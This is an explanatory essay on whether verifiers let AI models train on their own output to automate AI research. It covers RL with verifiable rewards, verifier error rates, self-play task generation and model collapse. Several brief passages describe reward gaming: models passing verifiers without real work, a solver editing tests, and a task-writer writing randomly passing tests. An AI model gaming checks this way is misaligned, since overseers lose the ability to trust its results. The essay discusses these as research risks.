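# Does cheap verification let AI generate its own training data for automating AI research?

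## What is the argument, and who holds or doubts it?

AI companies train language models in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next fragment of text, or token, across an enormous body of human writing. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that led to good results. Both stages need data, and useful data is getting harder to find. The companies are also trying to automate AI research, including building the next model.

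A computer can run code, check a proof and score a machine-learning experiment. So in AI research, perhaps more than in any other field, a model could produce its own training data by making many attempts and training on the ones that pass. If this works well enough, a shortage of human writing need not prevent AI from doing AI research.

### Why training data has become a constraint

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) forecast that training sets would grow to about the size of the total stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if companies trained models on unusually large amounts of text for the models' size. They listed synthetic data among the ways to continue past that point.

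That window has now opened. In *A Stargate for Data*, the AI researcher Will Depue estimates that there are about 300 trillion tokens of useful public text and expects companies to run out soon. RL eased the shortage somewhat because it relies instead on maths and coding tasks whose answers a computer can grade. But many of those tasks also came from the internet, and Depue writes that "we're quickly running dry of hard tasks for RL as well." By Depue's figures, AI companies already pay outside data vendors roughly $7 billion a year. They also make their own data, and the AI news site Transformer, in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, reports guesses that this takes around a fifth of their computing power.

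Synthetic data is training data made by models rather than people. Self-generated data is synthetic data that comes from the model being trained or an earlier version of it. The difference matters most for the leading companies. A company can improve a small model by training it on the outputs of a large one, and Transformer reports that the major companies do this routinely. But the strongest model has no stronger model to copy, so if it trains on machine output, most of that output will have to be its own, and something will have to separate the good attempts from the bad.

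A verifier is any procedure that judges whether an output is correct or good. Examples include a proof checker, a suite of software tests, a benchmark score, and a second model that grades answers, though some of these deserve much more trust than others. Companies often bundle a verifier with a task and a setting in which to attempt it, and this bundle is called an RL environment.

### Why checking can be easier than finding

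The argument depends on answers being easier to check than to find. A case from July 2026 shows how much easier checking can be.

A polynomial map takes a list of numbers and returns another list, using only addition and multiplication. Some of these maps are reversible close up: around any given point, different inputs give different outputs. (The technical condition is that the map's Jacobian determinant, which measures how it stretches space near a point, is a constant other than zero.) The Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old idea in algebra, held that every such map is reversible overall. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to find a map that breaks the rule, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* recounts. Here it is in full:

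F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z )

Half of the check needs only school arithmetic. The input (0, 0, −1/4) gives the output (−1/4, 0, 0). For the input (1, −3/2, 13/2), 1 + xy is −1/2, so the first coordinate of the output is −13/16 + 9/16, which is also −1/4, and the other two coordinates are 0. Two different inputs give the same output, so the map can't be reversed. The other half is to confirm that the determinant is the same non-zero number, −2, everywhere, which a computer algebra program can do almost at once. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the map in Isabelle, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows. They published the check in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* on 20 July, the date they give for Alpöge's announcement.

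Finding the map was harder than checking it. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao called the verification "extremely quick" and then explained why the map looks like a miracle. Its determinant could in principle be a polynomial of degree 18, so about 1,300 coefficients must all be zero for the determinant to be constant. A polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so the three polynomials that make up the map have far fewer coefficients than conditions to meet. Tao judged that a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find it.

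This example is an especially favorable case for the argument, for two reasons. First, a counterexample is a single object that anyone can test. If the conjecture had been true, mathematicians would have needed a proof that covered every possible map, and a long proof in ordinary prose can take experts months to check. Second, mathematicians had stated the question long before and agreed on what would settle it, whereas much of research consists of finding such a question.

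The general statement comes from the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, a blog post of 2025. The law holds that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. Wei spells out "verifiable" as five properties:

- people agree on what a good solution is;
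- checking one solution takes seconds;
- many checks can run at the same time;
- the result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely;
- the check can rank solutions, and does more than pass or fail them.

Many tasks are not much easier to check than to do. Wei's example of an easy case is sudoku, where a finished grid takes moments to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. A new diet is easy to propose, but it might take years to learn whether it benefits people. Preparation can make checking easier. A maths problem becomes trivial to grade once somebody has written an answer key, and a coding problem once somebody has written thorough tests, but a person or a model has to do that harder work first.

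Wei's main evidence for the law is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But Wei also observes that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. If so, the record consists almost entirely of verifiable tasks and reveals little about how AI would have done on others. The phrase "possible to solve" also makes the law hard to refute, because if some easily checked task resists AI for decades, a defender can say that it was never solvable. The law is best read as a rule of thumb with a good mechanism behind it, which is that fast, accurate checks let a model make many attempts and learn from each. Wei uses the word "rule" in another version of the post, on the same page as *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*. That version also distinguishes the idea from the P = NP question in computer science, which is about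 how long computation must take. Wei's rule makes no claim about how long AI will need, and it extends to physical tasks such as finding a better catalyst.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, reached much the same view in *Verifiability*. He says a practice environment should let a model start over, make many attempts and get an automatic reward for each. He is blunter about skills that can't be practised this way, which he says have to come from imitating people or from generalisation, "fingers crossed".

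### The argument, step by step

Applied to AI research, the idea becomes an argument with four premises and a conclusion, each listed below with the question that tests it.

1. AI research consists largely of coding, mathematics and experiments. *Can research judgement, the part that is none of these, be measured?*
2. Computers can check the outcomes of that work cheaply. *How cheap and reliable are the checks, and what happens when models satisfy the verifier without doing the work?*
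3. Output that passes the check is good training data. *How does a verifier turn a model's attempts into data, and does training on its own output make a model worse?*
4. Training on such data improves AI research as a whole. *Do skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to the rest of research, and if they don't, can judgement be trained without a clean verifier?*
5. So a shortage of data will not hold back the automation of AI research. *How much would this change forecasts of AI improving AI?*

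Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is a prominent defender of the first premise. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) writes that the field mostly repeats a loop in which researchers take a system that works well, scale it up, see what breaks, find the engineering fix, and scale it again. In his view, new ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, are rare, and much of the remaining work is running variations on existing experiments.

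Clark backs this with results on tasks from AI development. In one of them, Anthropic asks its models to speed up the training of a small language model as much as possible. The average speed-up rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026, and a human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of four times. The task is real AI engineering and the improvement is dramatic, but the result can be graded by timing the training run. Clark concedes that kernels, the low-level code that maps a model's arithmetic onto chips, are also unusually easy to verify. Clark thinks AI can now automate vast swathes of AI engineering, but leaves open how much of AI research it can automate.

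The word "largely" in the first premise therefore matters. If checkable work fills 80% of a research team's time and AI makes all of it instantaneous, the team works only five times as fast, because the other 20% takes as long as before. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, described something similar from practice in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. He said that a model may write far more code than a person without making anyone a hundred times as productive, and that the work gets stuck where the model has worse judgement or can't check itself well enough.

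This is why the argument depends so heavily on the fourth premise. Even if the first three are true, a model could have unlimited excellent data on code, proofs and small experiments, and become superb at all of them, without getting better at choosing which experiments to run.

### Who holds what

The conclusion is about automating research, but people easily confuse it with the further claim that a software intelligence explosion would follow. In such an explosion, AI progress accelerates because AI improves AI software, while the stock of computer chips stays roughly fixed. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of the research group Epoch AI give the usual condition for this. If doubling research effort more than doubles software efficiency, each round of improvement speeds up the next. If it less than doubles efficiency, the process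 fizzles out. Data matters here too, because some apparent software progress may really come from better training data. Ho and Whitfill note that if most of it did, an explosion would look less likely.

Those who expect fast progress tend to start from the second premise. In conversation with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, Dwarkesh Patel divided Greenblatt's case into three claims. The first is that AI research and development "is very verifiable". The second claim is that automating it could fit four or five years of progress into one. Clark estimates a 60% or greater chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without human involvement will exist by the end of 2028.

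Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, has examined the role of data most closely. In *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), he argues that data bottlenecks will slow a software intelligence explosion, especially early on, but won't stop it from accelerating.

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, is the main doubter. He told Transformer that AI research requires many skills, from designing experiments to running huge computing clusters, and that the data for much of this does not exist yet. It is in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has run, and would take months or years to collect.

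*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) is mostly about the rest of the economy, and assumes for the sake of argument that AI research does get automated. It treats coding as the great exception among human tasks, because the code that people leave behind is the task itself, while for most other work the internet holds only descriptions and advice. That supports the first premise, but the same reasoning weakens the argument for the parts of research that aren't code. A published paper describes a finished experiment but seldom records which ideas the researchers dropped or why, and a model would need that information to learn good judgement.

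Davidson doesn't deny any of this. The Forethought essay says that coding data is abundant but that there is "much less data demonstrating (e.g.) good research taste", and that data bottlenecks might significantly delay the automation of AI research. Its confident title refers to the explosion that would follow that automation. So even Davidson accepts the fifth step only with conditions, and both sides agree that there is a gap.

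They disagree about how hard it is to fill. Davidson points out that AI research happens inside AI companies, which can see exactly where a model goes wrong and have their own experts and models write demonstrations, tests and practice tasks to address those failures. Transformer also spoke to Peter McIntyre, who runs Trajectory Labs, which builds RL environments for several leading AI companies. McIntyre says that the work depends heavily on scarce human experts, and that "if you try to do it too quickly, you'll just produce slop." This claim deserves somewhat less weight because McIntyre's firm sells that expertise, and the example McIntyre gave was about defending models against attack, which is a small part of AI research. But the firm is building these environments now, and McIntyre's account suggests that a check can take a lot of expert work to build even if it is easy to run. We can't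 tell from McIntyre's experience whether AI will soon be able to build good checks by itself.

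## How does a verifier turn a model's own attempts into training data?

The argument's third premise is that model output makes good training data if it passes a check. A model's raw output mixes good attempts with bad ones, and training on all of it would mostly teach the model to do what it already does. The verifier shows which attempts worked.

### The loop

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek published a detailed account of how it trained a reasoning model this way. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, began with a pretrained model and repeated four steps:

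1. Obtain a task with a checkable answer, such as a competition maths problem with a known solution or a programming problem with a set of tests.
2. Sample many attempts. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and they differed because a model picks each token partly at random.
3. Run the verifier. A program compared each maths answer with the reference answer, and ran each piece of code against the tests. A correct attempt earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned 0, with a separate reward for laying out the answer in the right format.
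4. Train the model on the results.

There are two ways to do the last step. One is fine-tuning, where the company trains the model to imitate the accepted attempts token by token, as if they were human writing. DeepSeek did this partway through training. It had a version of the model that had already been through some RL answer each question several times, and kept only the correct and readable answers, which left about 600,000 examples.

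The other is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which also learns from the failures. DeepSeek's method compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same question:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here G is the number of attempts in the group, which was 16, and r_i is the reward for attempt i. The mean is the group's average reward, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. A_i is called the advantage. Training makes every token in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Two other terms stop the model from changing too much in one step or drifting too far from an earlier version of itself.

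Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one attempt is correct, its advantage is about +3.9, so training reinforces a rare success much more strongly than a common one.

If all 16 attempts succeed, or all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model learns nothing from the question, however much computing it used. This happens often on hard tasks. When a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem, about 81% of groups of 16 contain both a success and a failure. At a 1% chance, only about 15% do. At zero, none ever will, and Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show mathematically that learning on such a task never starts. (Whether RLVR can teach a model anything it couldn't already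 do occasionally is a harder question, and it depends on how skills carry over between tasks.)

The loop works very well on suitable tasks. DeepSeek's RL-only model went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school maths competition, without imitating any human-written reasoning during that training. The run took 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, with about 16 attempts per question, or about 5.3 million attempts in total.

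### How clean the accepted data is

Verifiers make mistakes, and the same mistakes do more damage on harder tasks. Let p be the solve rate, the share of the model's attempts that are in fact correct. Let t be the true positive rate, the share of correct attempts that the verifier accepts, and let f be the false positive rate, the share of wrong attempts that it accepts. A fraction pt of all attempts is then both correct and accepted, and a fraction (1 − p)f is wrong but accepted anyway. So the share of the accepted data that is correct is:

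purity = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a verifier accepts every correct attempt and 2% of wrong ones. If the model solves a task 10% of the time, 1,000 attempts include 100 correct ones, all accepted, and 900 wrong ones, of which 18 are accepted. Purity, the share of accepted attempts that are correct, is 100/118, or about 85%. If the model solves the task 1% of the time, the verifier accepts 10 correct attempts and about 20 wrong ones, and purity drops to about 34%. The verifier's error rates haven't changed, but there are now a tenth as many correct attempts and slightly more wrong ones.

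As a rule of thumb, when a verifier accepts nearly all correct work, more than half of the accepted data is wrong once the solve rate falls below the false positive rate. At a solve rate of 1%, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.1% for 90% of the accepted data to be correct. The false positive rate may also rise on harder tasks, since Rad and colleagues expect tests to cover less of what matters as programming problems get harder. If it rose to 5% at the same solve rate, 17% of the accepted data would be correct.

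The share of accepted answers that are correct depends heavily on the type of verifier. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors. In one comparison on maths problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers but accepted no wrong ones, so everything it accepted was correct at any solve rate. A language model doing the same job accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. With those error rates and a solve rate of 10%, only 22% of the answers it accepted would be correct.

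Still, 34% of the accepted attempts are correct, compared with 1% of the model's raw output. The formula implies that filtering raises the share of correct attempts whenever t is greater than f. If the model learned to reproduce the accepted attempts exactly, its solve rate on that task would rise to 34%, and a second round of filtering and training would raise it to 96%.

That second step assumes the verifier makes its mistakes at random, but a test suite usually doesn't. If no test uses an empty input, a program that crashes on empty inputs will pass every time. The second round would then accept the same wrong programs as the first, and purity would stay at 34%.

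RLVR tolerates random errors better than fine-tuning does, because it also makes rejected attempts less likely. In the 1% example, the verifier rejects 98% of wrong attempts, so on average training still pushes the model towards correct work. Rad and colleagues worked out that the model improves if t − f is positive, with random errors mainly slowing it down, and gets worse if t − f is negative. They tested this by training a small model on Python problems while deliberately corrupting the verdicts, and accuracy rose or fell as they had predicted.

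Slower learning can still leave a model with a lower score when the computing budget is fixed. Gupta and Joshi tabulate results from that experiment, in which the model scored 20.8 with clean verdicts. When t − f was 0.3, it scored 16.0 if most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6 if most were false positives. The theory also covers only random errors. If a model can learn to produce a kind of wrong answer that the verifier accepts, RLVR reinforces that kind of answer, and the outcome can be much worse.

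### What a correct example costs

Each attempt costs something to generate and something to check, and a fraction pt of attempts end up both correct and accepted. The average cost of one correct example is therefore:

cost per correct kept example = (generation cost + checking cost) / (pt)

The table below assumes that an attempt costs $1 to generate and that the verifier accepts all correct work. It compares a unit test (a small automatic test of a piece of code) that costs one cent a run with an experiment that costs $100. These prices are illustrative. The purity column keeps the false positive rate at 2%.

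| Solve rate | Purity | Cost with a one-cent test | Cost with a $100 experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | $2.02 | $202 |
| 10% | 85% | $10.10 | $1,010 |
| 1% | 34% | $101 | $10,100 |
| 0.1% | 5% | $1,010 | $101,000 |

Checking an attempt with a unit test is almost free, so nearly all of the money goes on generating attempts. When the check is the experiment, it makes up 99% of the cost, and a cheaper or faster model would barely help. At $100 each, checking DeepSeek's 5.3 million attempts would have cost over $500 million. Time can be as limiting as money. DeepSeek did little large-scale RL on software engineering because the evaluations took too long, and most experiments take much longer than those evaluations.

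A company can reduce this cost by running a cheap check first and paying for the experiment only when an attempt passes. Suppose the one-cent test accepts all correct attempts and 2% of wrong ones. At a solve rate of 1%, only about 3% of attempts would need the experiment, and the cost of a correct example would fall from $10,100 to about $400. This works only if a cheap test can predict the result of the expensive one. A unit test can catch broken code but not a bad idea that has been coded correctly. The savings therefore depend on what AI research experiments cost and on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones.

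### How little one verdict teaches

A pass or fail verdict carries at most one bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. As Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, point out, k attempts at a task can therefore provide at most k bits. If one answer is much more likely than the other, the verdict is less of a surprise and carries less. For a solve rate of p, the exact amount is:

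information per verdict = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This comes to one bit at a solve rate of 50%, about 0.47 bits at 10% and about 0.08 bits at 1%. It is zero at 0% or 100%, so the model learns nothing from a task it always or never solves.

The limit matters more as tasks get longer, because a long attempt still gets only one verdict. Late in DeepSeek's run, each attempt could be up to 65,536 tokens long, so a group of 16 could use about a million tokens and return at most 16 bits of feedback. In pretraining, the model gets a correction at every token. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that an hour of RL gives a model a thousand to a million times less information than an hour of pretraining.

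A single verdict also doesn't identify which part of an attempt made it succeed or fail. In DeepSeek's method, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If a model spends a day on an experiment and ruins it with one bad line of analysis, training discourages the good design along with the bad line. Separating the two takes many more attempts, and in AI research each might need its own experiment.

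However, a few bits can improve a model a lot if they are the right ones. Morris and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behavior, on school maths problems. They let training change only 13 values, which take up 26 bytes. RL raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, while fine-tuning on worked solutions with the same 13 values reached only 83%. Their explanation is that a worked solution contains many details that don't affect whether the answer is right, all of which the model has to learn, while a reward depends only on correctness.

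26 bytes probably don't contain much new mathematics. The model could probably already do most of what these problems required, and RL made it do so reliably. Morris and colleagues note that this family of models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. So the result is good evidence that sparse verdicts can bring out an existing skill, but weaker evidence that they can build one from almost nothing.

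Developers can also collect more than a pass-or-fail result, because a failed program produces error messages and a list of the tests it failed. *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a 2026 blog post, describes a method called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization that uses this feedback. The model sees the feedback on its attempt, and training then teaches it to respond as it would have if it had seen the feedback beforehand. This gives a training signal at every token instead of one at the end. The method works best where failures come with explanations, as they do in code, but an experiment that finds no improvement might not show why.

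### Where the tasks come from

The loop produces plenty of attempts, but it still needs tasks. DeepSeek's reasoning tasks came mostly from people and included 26,000 maths questions from exams and competitions, 17,000 competitive programming problems, and 8,000 bugs from real software projects. The company left out mathematical proofs because they were too hard to verify.

Some of the programming problems had no public tests, so an earlier DeepSeek model wrote programs to generate tests that could serve as the verifier. Many of these tests were faulty, and the company relied on human work to find the good ones. It ran the tests on solutions that people had already submitted, threw out those that gave wrong results for correct solutions, and picked those that caught mistakes in incorrect ones.

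More recent models follow a similar pattern on a larger scale. *Recursive Self-Improvement* describes one developer that started with 102 million pull requests, which are proposed changes to public code. It kept those that people had merged and that changed both code and tests. An AI agent then turned them into working practice environments, using the problems, solutions and tests that people had supplied.

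In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a single model both writes the tasks, which are short Python puzzles, and solves them. The solver has to predict a program's output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits some examples. Running the program produces the answer key, so the model never has to supply it. Python also rejects puzzles whose programs crash, use unsafe functions or give different outputs when run twice.

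The model gets a reward for writing puzzles as well as for solving them. The reward for writing a puzzle is zero if the model always or never solves it. Otherwise it is one minus the solve rate, so it is highest for puzzles the model rarely solves. Starting from a single trivial program, this training raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on standard coding and maths benchmarks by 10.2 points. A 3-billion-parameter model gained 5.7 points and a 14-billion-parameter model gained 13.2.

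The 7-billion-parameter model finished 1.8 points ahead of the best comparable model trained on human-selected problems, but the models started from different versions of the same base model, which weakens the comparison. When both methods started from the same Llama-family model, human-selected maths problems gave the larger gain, 4.5 points against 3.2. "Zero data" refers only to this stage of training, since all of these models had already learned from an enormous amount of human code and text.

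In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue that a model can learn only a limited amount from puzzles like these. (This is Yuxiang Wei of Meta, not the Jason Wei who proposed verifier's law.) They write that someone who could interact only with Python might master every detail of the language but would never learn what is in real software projects. So their system works inside real projects. One copy of the model breaks some working code and removes the tests that would reveal the damage. Another copy is shown the removed tests and has to repair the code.

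Automatic checks make sure that each bug is real. The tests must pass before the model's changes and fail after them, and every file the model changed must contribute to the failure. Before grading a repair, the system restores the original test files, so the solver can't pass by editing them.

This training raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training it stayed ahead of a version that learned from human-written problem descriptions and tests in the same projects. This is strong evidence that a model can write useful practice tasks for itself. It took 512 high-end chips, though, and it still relied on people in several ways:

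- The system needs real projects that people have written, with all the supporting software already installed.
- When the researchers simply asked for bugs, the model made trivial one-line changes. The best results came from instructions to delete large pieces of code or to undo past changes from the project's history, much of which is a record of human improvements.
- Rewarding the model for bugs of the right difficulty made almost no difference compared with rewarding it for any valid bug. The researchers suspect that eight repair attempts per bug give too noisy a measure of difficulty.

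Wei and colleagues also explain how such a system could stop making progress. The task-writer gets the highest reward when the solver succeeds about 20% of the time. It could reach that rate by writing a test that passes at random 20% of the time, which would teach the solver nothing. Or it could find one narrow kind of difficulty, such as multiplying long numbers, and keep increasing it forever. They present these as theoretical risks, and advise tying the tasks to a wide range of real code and stopping the task-writer from straying far from its original instructions. In chess and Go, by contrast, more self-play can keep making a system stronger.

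Both systems start with an answer and work backwards to a question. Running a program gives the answer to a puzzle, and the original code shows that a bug can be fixed. Some AI research tasks could be made the same way. For example, a company could remove a known speed-up from its training code and ask a model to recover it. But an open research question has no known answer, so someone has to decide what would count as a good result and build a check for it.

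Environment builders such as McIntyre's Trajectory Labs still depend on experts there. Its work on defending models needs red teamers, people skilled at attacking them, and McIntyre told Transformer that there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire." Transformer reports that recordings of experts at work are probably too unstructured for current training methods to use instead.

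Mechanize, another company that builds environments, is similarly painstaking. Reed reports the company as saying that each environment takes one engineer about a week and fixes one failure observed in a leading model. At that rate, 10,000 environments would take about 200 engineer-years. Even at $1 million per engineer-year, this would cost $200 million, a small fraction of what AI companies already pay data vendors each year, so money is unlikely to be the main constraint. It is harder to find enough people who can recognise what a leading model is doing wrong and write a check for it. In AI research, these are often the people whose work the companies want to automate.

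## Does training on its own output make a model worse?

Even with plenty of tasks and good checks, the loop trains a model on text that a model wrote, which can make the model worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Nature, 2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues trained a series of language models, each on the output of the one before. The models got worse, an effect they called model collapse.

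### How models forget

When each model trains only on the previous model's output, rare information disappears first, by chance. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions some obscure fact, and a model writes 1,000 documents to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact. If none does, the successor never learns it, and neither does any later model. Shumailov and colleagues show that if this process continues long enough, something that made up a share q of the original data disappears with probability 1 − q, which is 99.9% for the obscure fact.

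Variety shrinks too, and a bell curve shows how. Draw n numbers from a bell curve, fit a new bell curve to them, draw n numbers from the new curve, and repeat. The standard way to fit the curve measures how far the numbers are from their own average. They are always a little closer to their own average than to the true one, so the fit slightly underestimates the variance, a measure of spread. As Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, note, the expected estimate is (n − 1)/n of the true value. So after k generations:

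expected variance = (1 − 1/n)^k × original variance

With n = 100, the curve loses 1% of its variance per generation on average, and about 37% is left after 100 generations. With n = 1,000, about 90% is left.

A standard correction for this bias keeps the expected variance constant but doesn't prevent collapse. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1, and *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) contains a similar proof. This happens because the random errors multiply, so a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves the variance at 99% of where it started. The variance therefore shrinks in most runs but grows enough in a few to keep the average constant. With the correction and n = 100, the median run has about 36% of its variance left after 100 generations.

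The language-model experiment in the Nature paper was small. The researchers fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles, then fine-tuned each later model on its predecessor's output. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with more about churches, while the fifth-generation model wrote about something that had been translated into more than 100 languages. But when the researchers included a random 10% of the original data in every generation's training, the models got only slightly worse.

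### Keeping the old data

The bell curve collapses because each generation throws away all the earlier data. AI companies have no reason to do that. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta trained successive Llama models on 1.4 trillion, 2 trillion and 15 trillion tokens, presumably as both human and machine text accumulated.

"Is Model Collapse Inevitable?" tested this with small language models, of 9 to 125 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written. When each model's output replaced the previous training set, later models got steadily worse at predicting the original stories. When the output was added to all the earlier data, later models did as well as the first or better. The extra volume of data doesn't explain this, because models trained on equally large sets containing only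 the previous model's output still got worse, though more slowly.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a limit on the damage for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. By generation i, the newest batch is one of i equal batches, so its random error moves the fitted line only 1/i as far as it would if the model trained on that batch alone, and adds only 1/i² as much squared error. Over the generations, these fractions add up to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The table shows the squared error in the simplest case, as a multiple of the first model's.

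| Generations | Replace old data | Replace it with ever larger synthetic sets | Add to old data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| Long-run limit | none | none | 1.64 |

Later work has mostly supported this result. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) extended the analysis to a much wider family of statistical models, for large samples. Turgeman and Tirer studied a more realistic case, in which each new batch mixes real and generated data and nobody can tell which is which. They proved that a refitted bell curve still converges on the truth if any fixed share of each batch is real, however small, or even if that share shrinks towards zero slowly enough. But convergence slows once more than half of each batch is generated, and becomes extremely slow as the real share approaches zero.

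Accumulating data doesn't always prevent a model from getting worse. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' own experiments, models that generated pictures of faces slowly got worse even when the data accumulated, and stopped producing details such as glasses. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that the guarantees hold only under some technical conditions. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites earlier findings that a model trained on accumulated data ends up worse than one trained only on real data.

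A model can avoid collapse without improving. In the table, the error never falls below 1, the error of the first model. Keeping the old data stops a model from losing what it learned, but the generated data adds nothing new. The argument about AI research holds only if each generation is better than the last.

### Filtering with a verifier

In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues tested whether a verifier could provide that improvement. They trained a small model on 200,000 solved examples to compute the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices. It got within 1% of the right answer on 20.2% of new matrices.

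The model then produced 50 candidate answers for each matrix. At least one candidate was right for 60.4% of the matrices, but the candidate the model rated most likely was right for only 19.2%. So the model could often produce a right answer but usually couldn't identify it.

Next they trained new models from scratch on up to 10 million of the first model's answers. Without filtering, the new model was worse than the first model, even with 50 times as many examples. With a perfect verifier that kept only the correct answers, the new model was nearly twice as accurate as the first model.

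The verifier doesn't have to be perfect. Feng and colleagues proved a condition for a simple case in which each question has two possible answers, the verifier makes its mistakes at random and there is unlimited data. In terms of the solve rate p and the verifier's true and false positive rates, t and f, the condition is:

1 − p < 1 / (1 + f/t)

This rearranges to pt > (1 − p)f, which means that more than half of the accepted answers are correct. The new model learns to get everything right if this holds and everything wrong if it doesn't. The result is extreme because each question has only one wrong answer, so all the mistakes reinforce the same answer, and with unlimited data the model learns the majority answer even when the majority is narrow.

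The eigenvalue model did better than this condition would suggest. Feng and colleagues deliberately weakened the verifier and found that the new model still beat the old one when the verifier accepted roughly half of the wrong answers. At that point, only about a third of the accepted answers would have been correct. This is probably because eigenvalues can be wrong in many different ways, so the mistakes partly cancel out. The result is encouraging for other tasks with many possible answers, but only if the verifier doesn't keep accepting the same kind of mistake.

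Their other experiment used news summaries, which have no single correct answer. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model on an eighth of a large collection of articles with professional summaries, then had it summarise the whole collection. They scored each summary by how many words it shared with the human one, and kept the best eighth. A model trained on those summaries beat one trained on all of the human summaries. But the verifier needed a human summary of every article, so the method didn't save any human work.

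When Feng and colleagues used Llama-3 as the verifier, it did about as well as picking summaries at random, even though it wrote better summaries than Llama-2. Llama-2 did better when it picked from its own summaries. They suggest that Llama-2 chose examples that were easy to learn from, and that the extra articles gave it new information. A company therefore can't assume that a stronger model will be a better verifier.

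### Where repeated filtering leads

Feng and colleagues filtered the data once, but a company trying to automate research would do so repeatedly. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied repeated filtering using linear regression. Their verifier uses a range of estimates of the true relationship and rejects data that falls too far from it. They call the middle of this range the verifier's "knowledge center".

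Filtering has two effects on the model. It removes some of the random error, which helps, but it also pulls the model towards any mistake in the verifier's idea of the truth. Early on there is a lot of random error to remove, so even a somewhat biased verifier makes the model better. After many rounds most of that error is gone and only the pull is left. Yi and colleagues proved that, with enough data in each round, the model ends up at the verifier's knowledge center:

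squared distance after k rounds ≤ ρ^(2k) × squared distance at the start + sampling noise

Here ρ is between 0 and 1. If ρ were 0.9, less than 2% of the original squared distance would remain after 20 rounds. If the verifier is exactly right, the model converges on the truth. If the verifier is slightly wrong, the model improves at first and then levels off or gets worse, and if it is badly wrong, the model can end up worse than it started.

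The same pattern appeared with a model that generates images of handwritten digits. It started with only 500 real images, and over 40 rounds a verifier kept the most realistic 10% of its output for it to train on. Its best score on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, was 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a model trained directly on 60,000 real images. But the verifier had trained on those same 60,000 images, so most of the improvement probably came indirectly from that real data. Verifiers trained on fewer real images brought smaller gains, and some eventually made the model worse.

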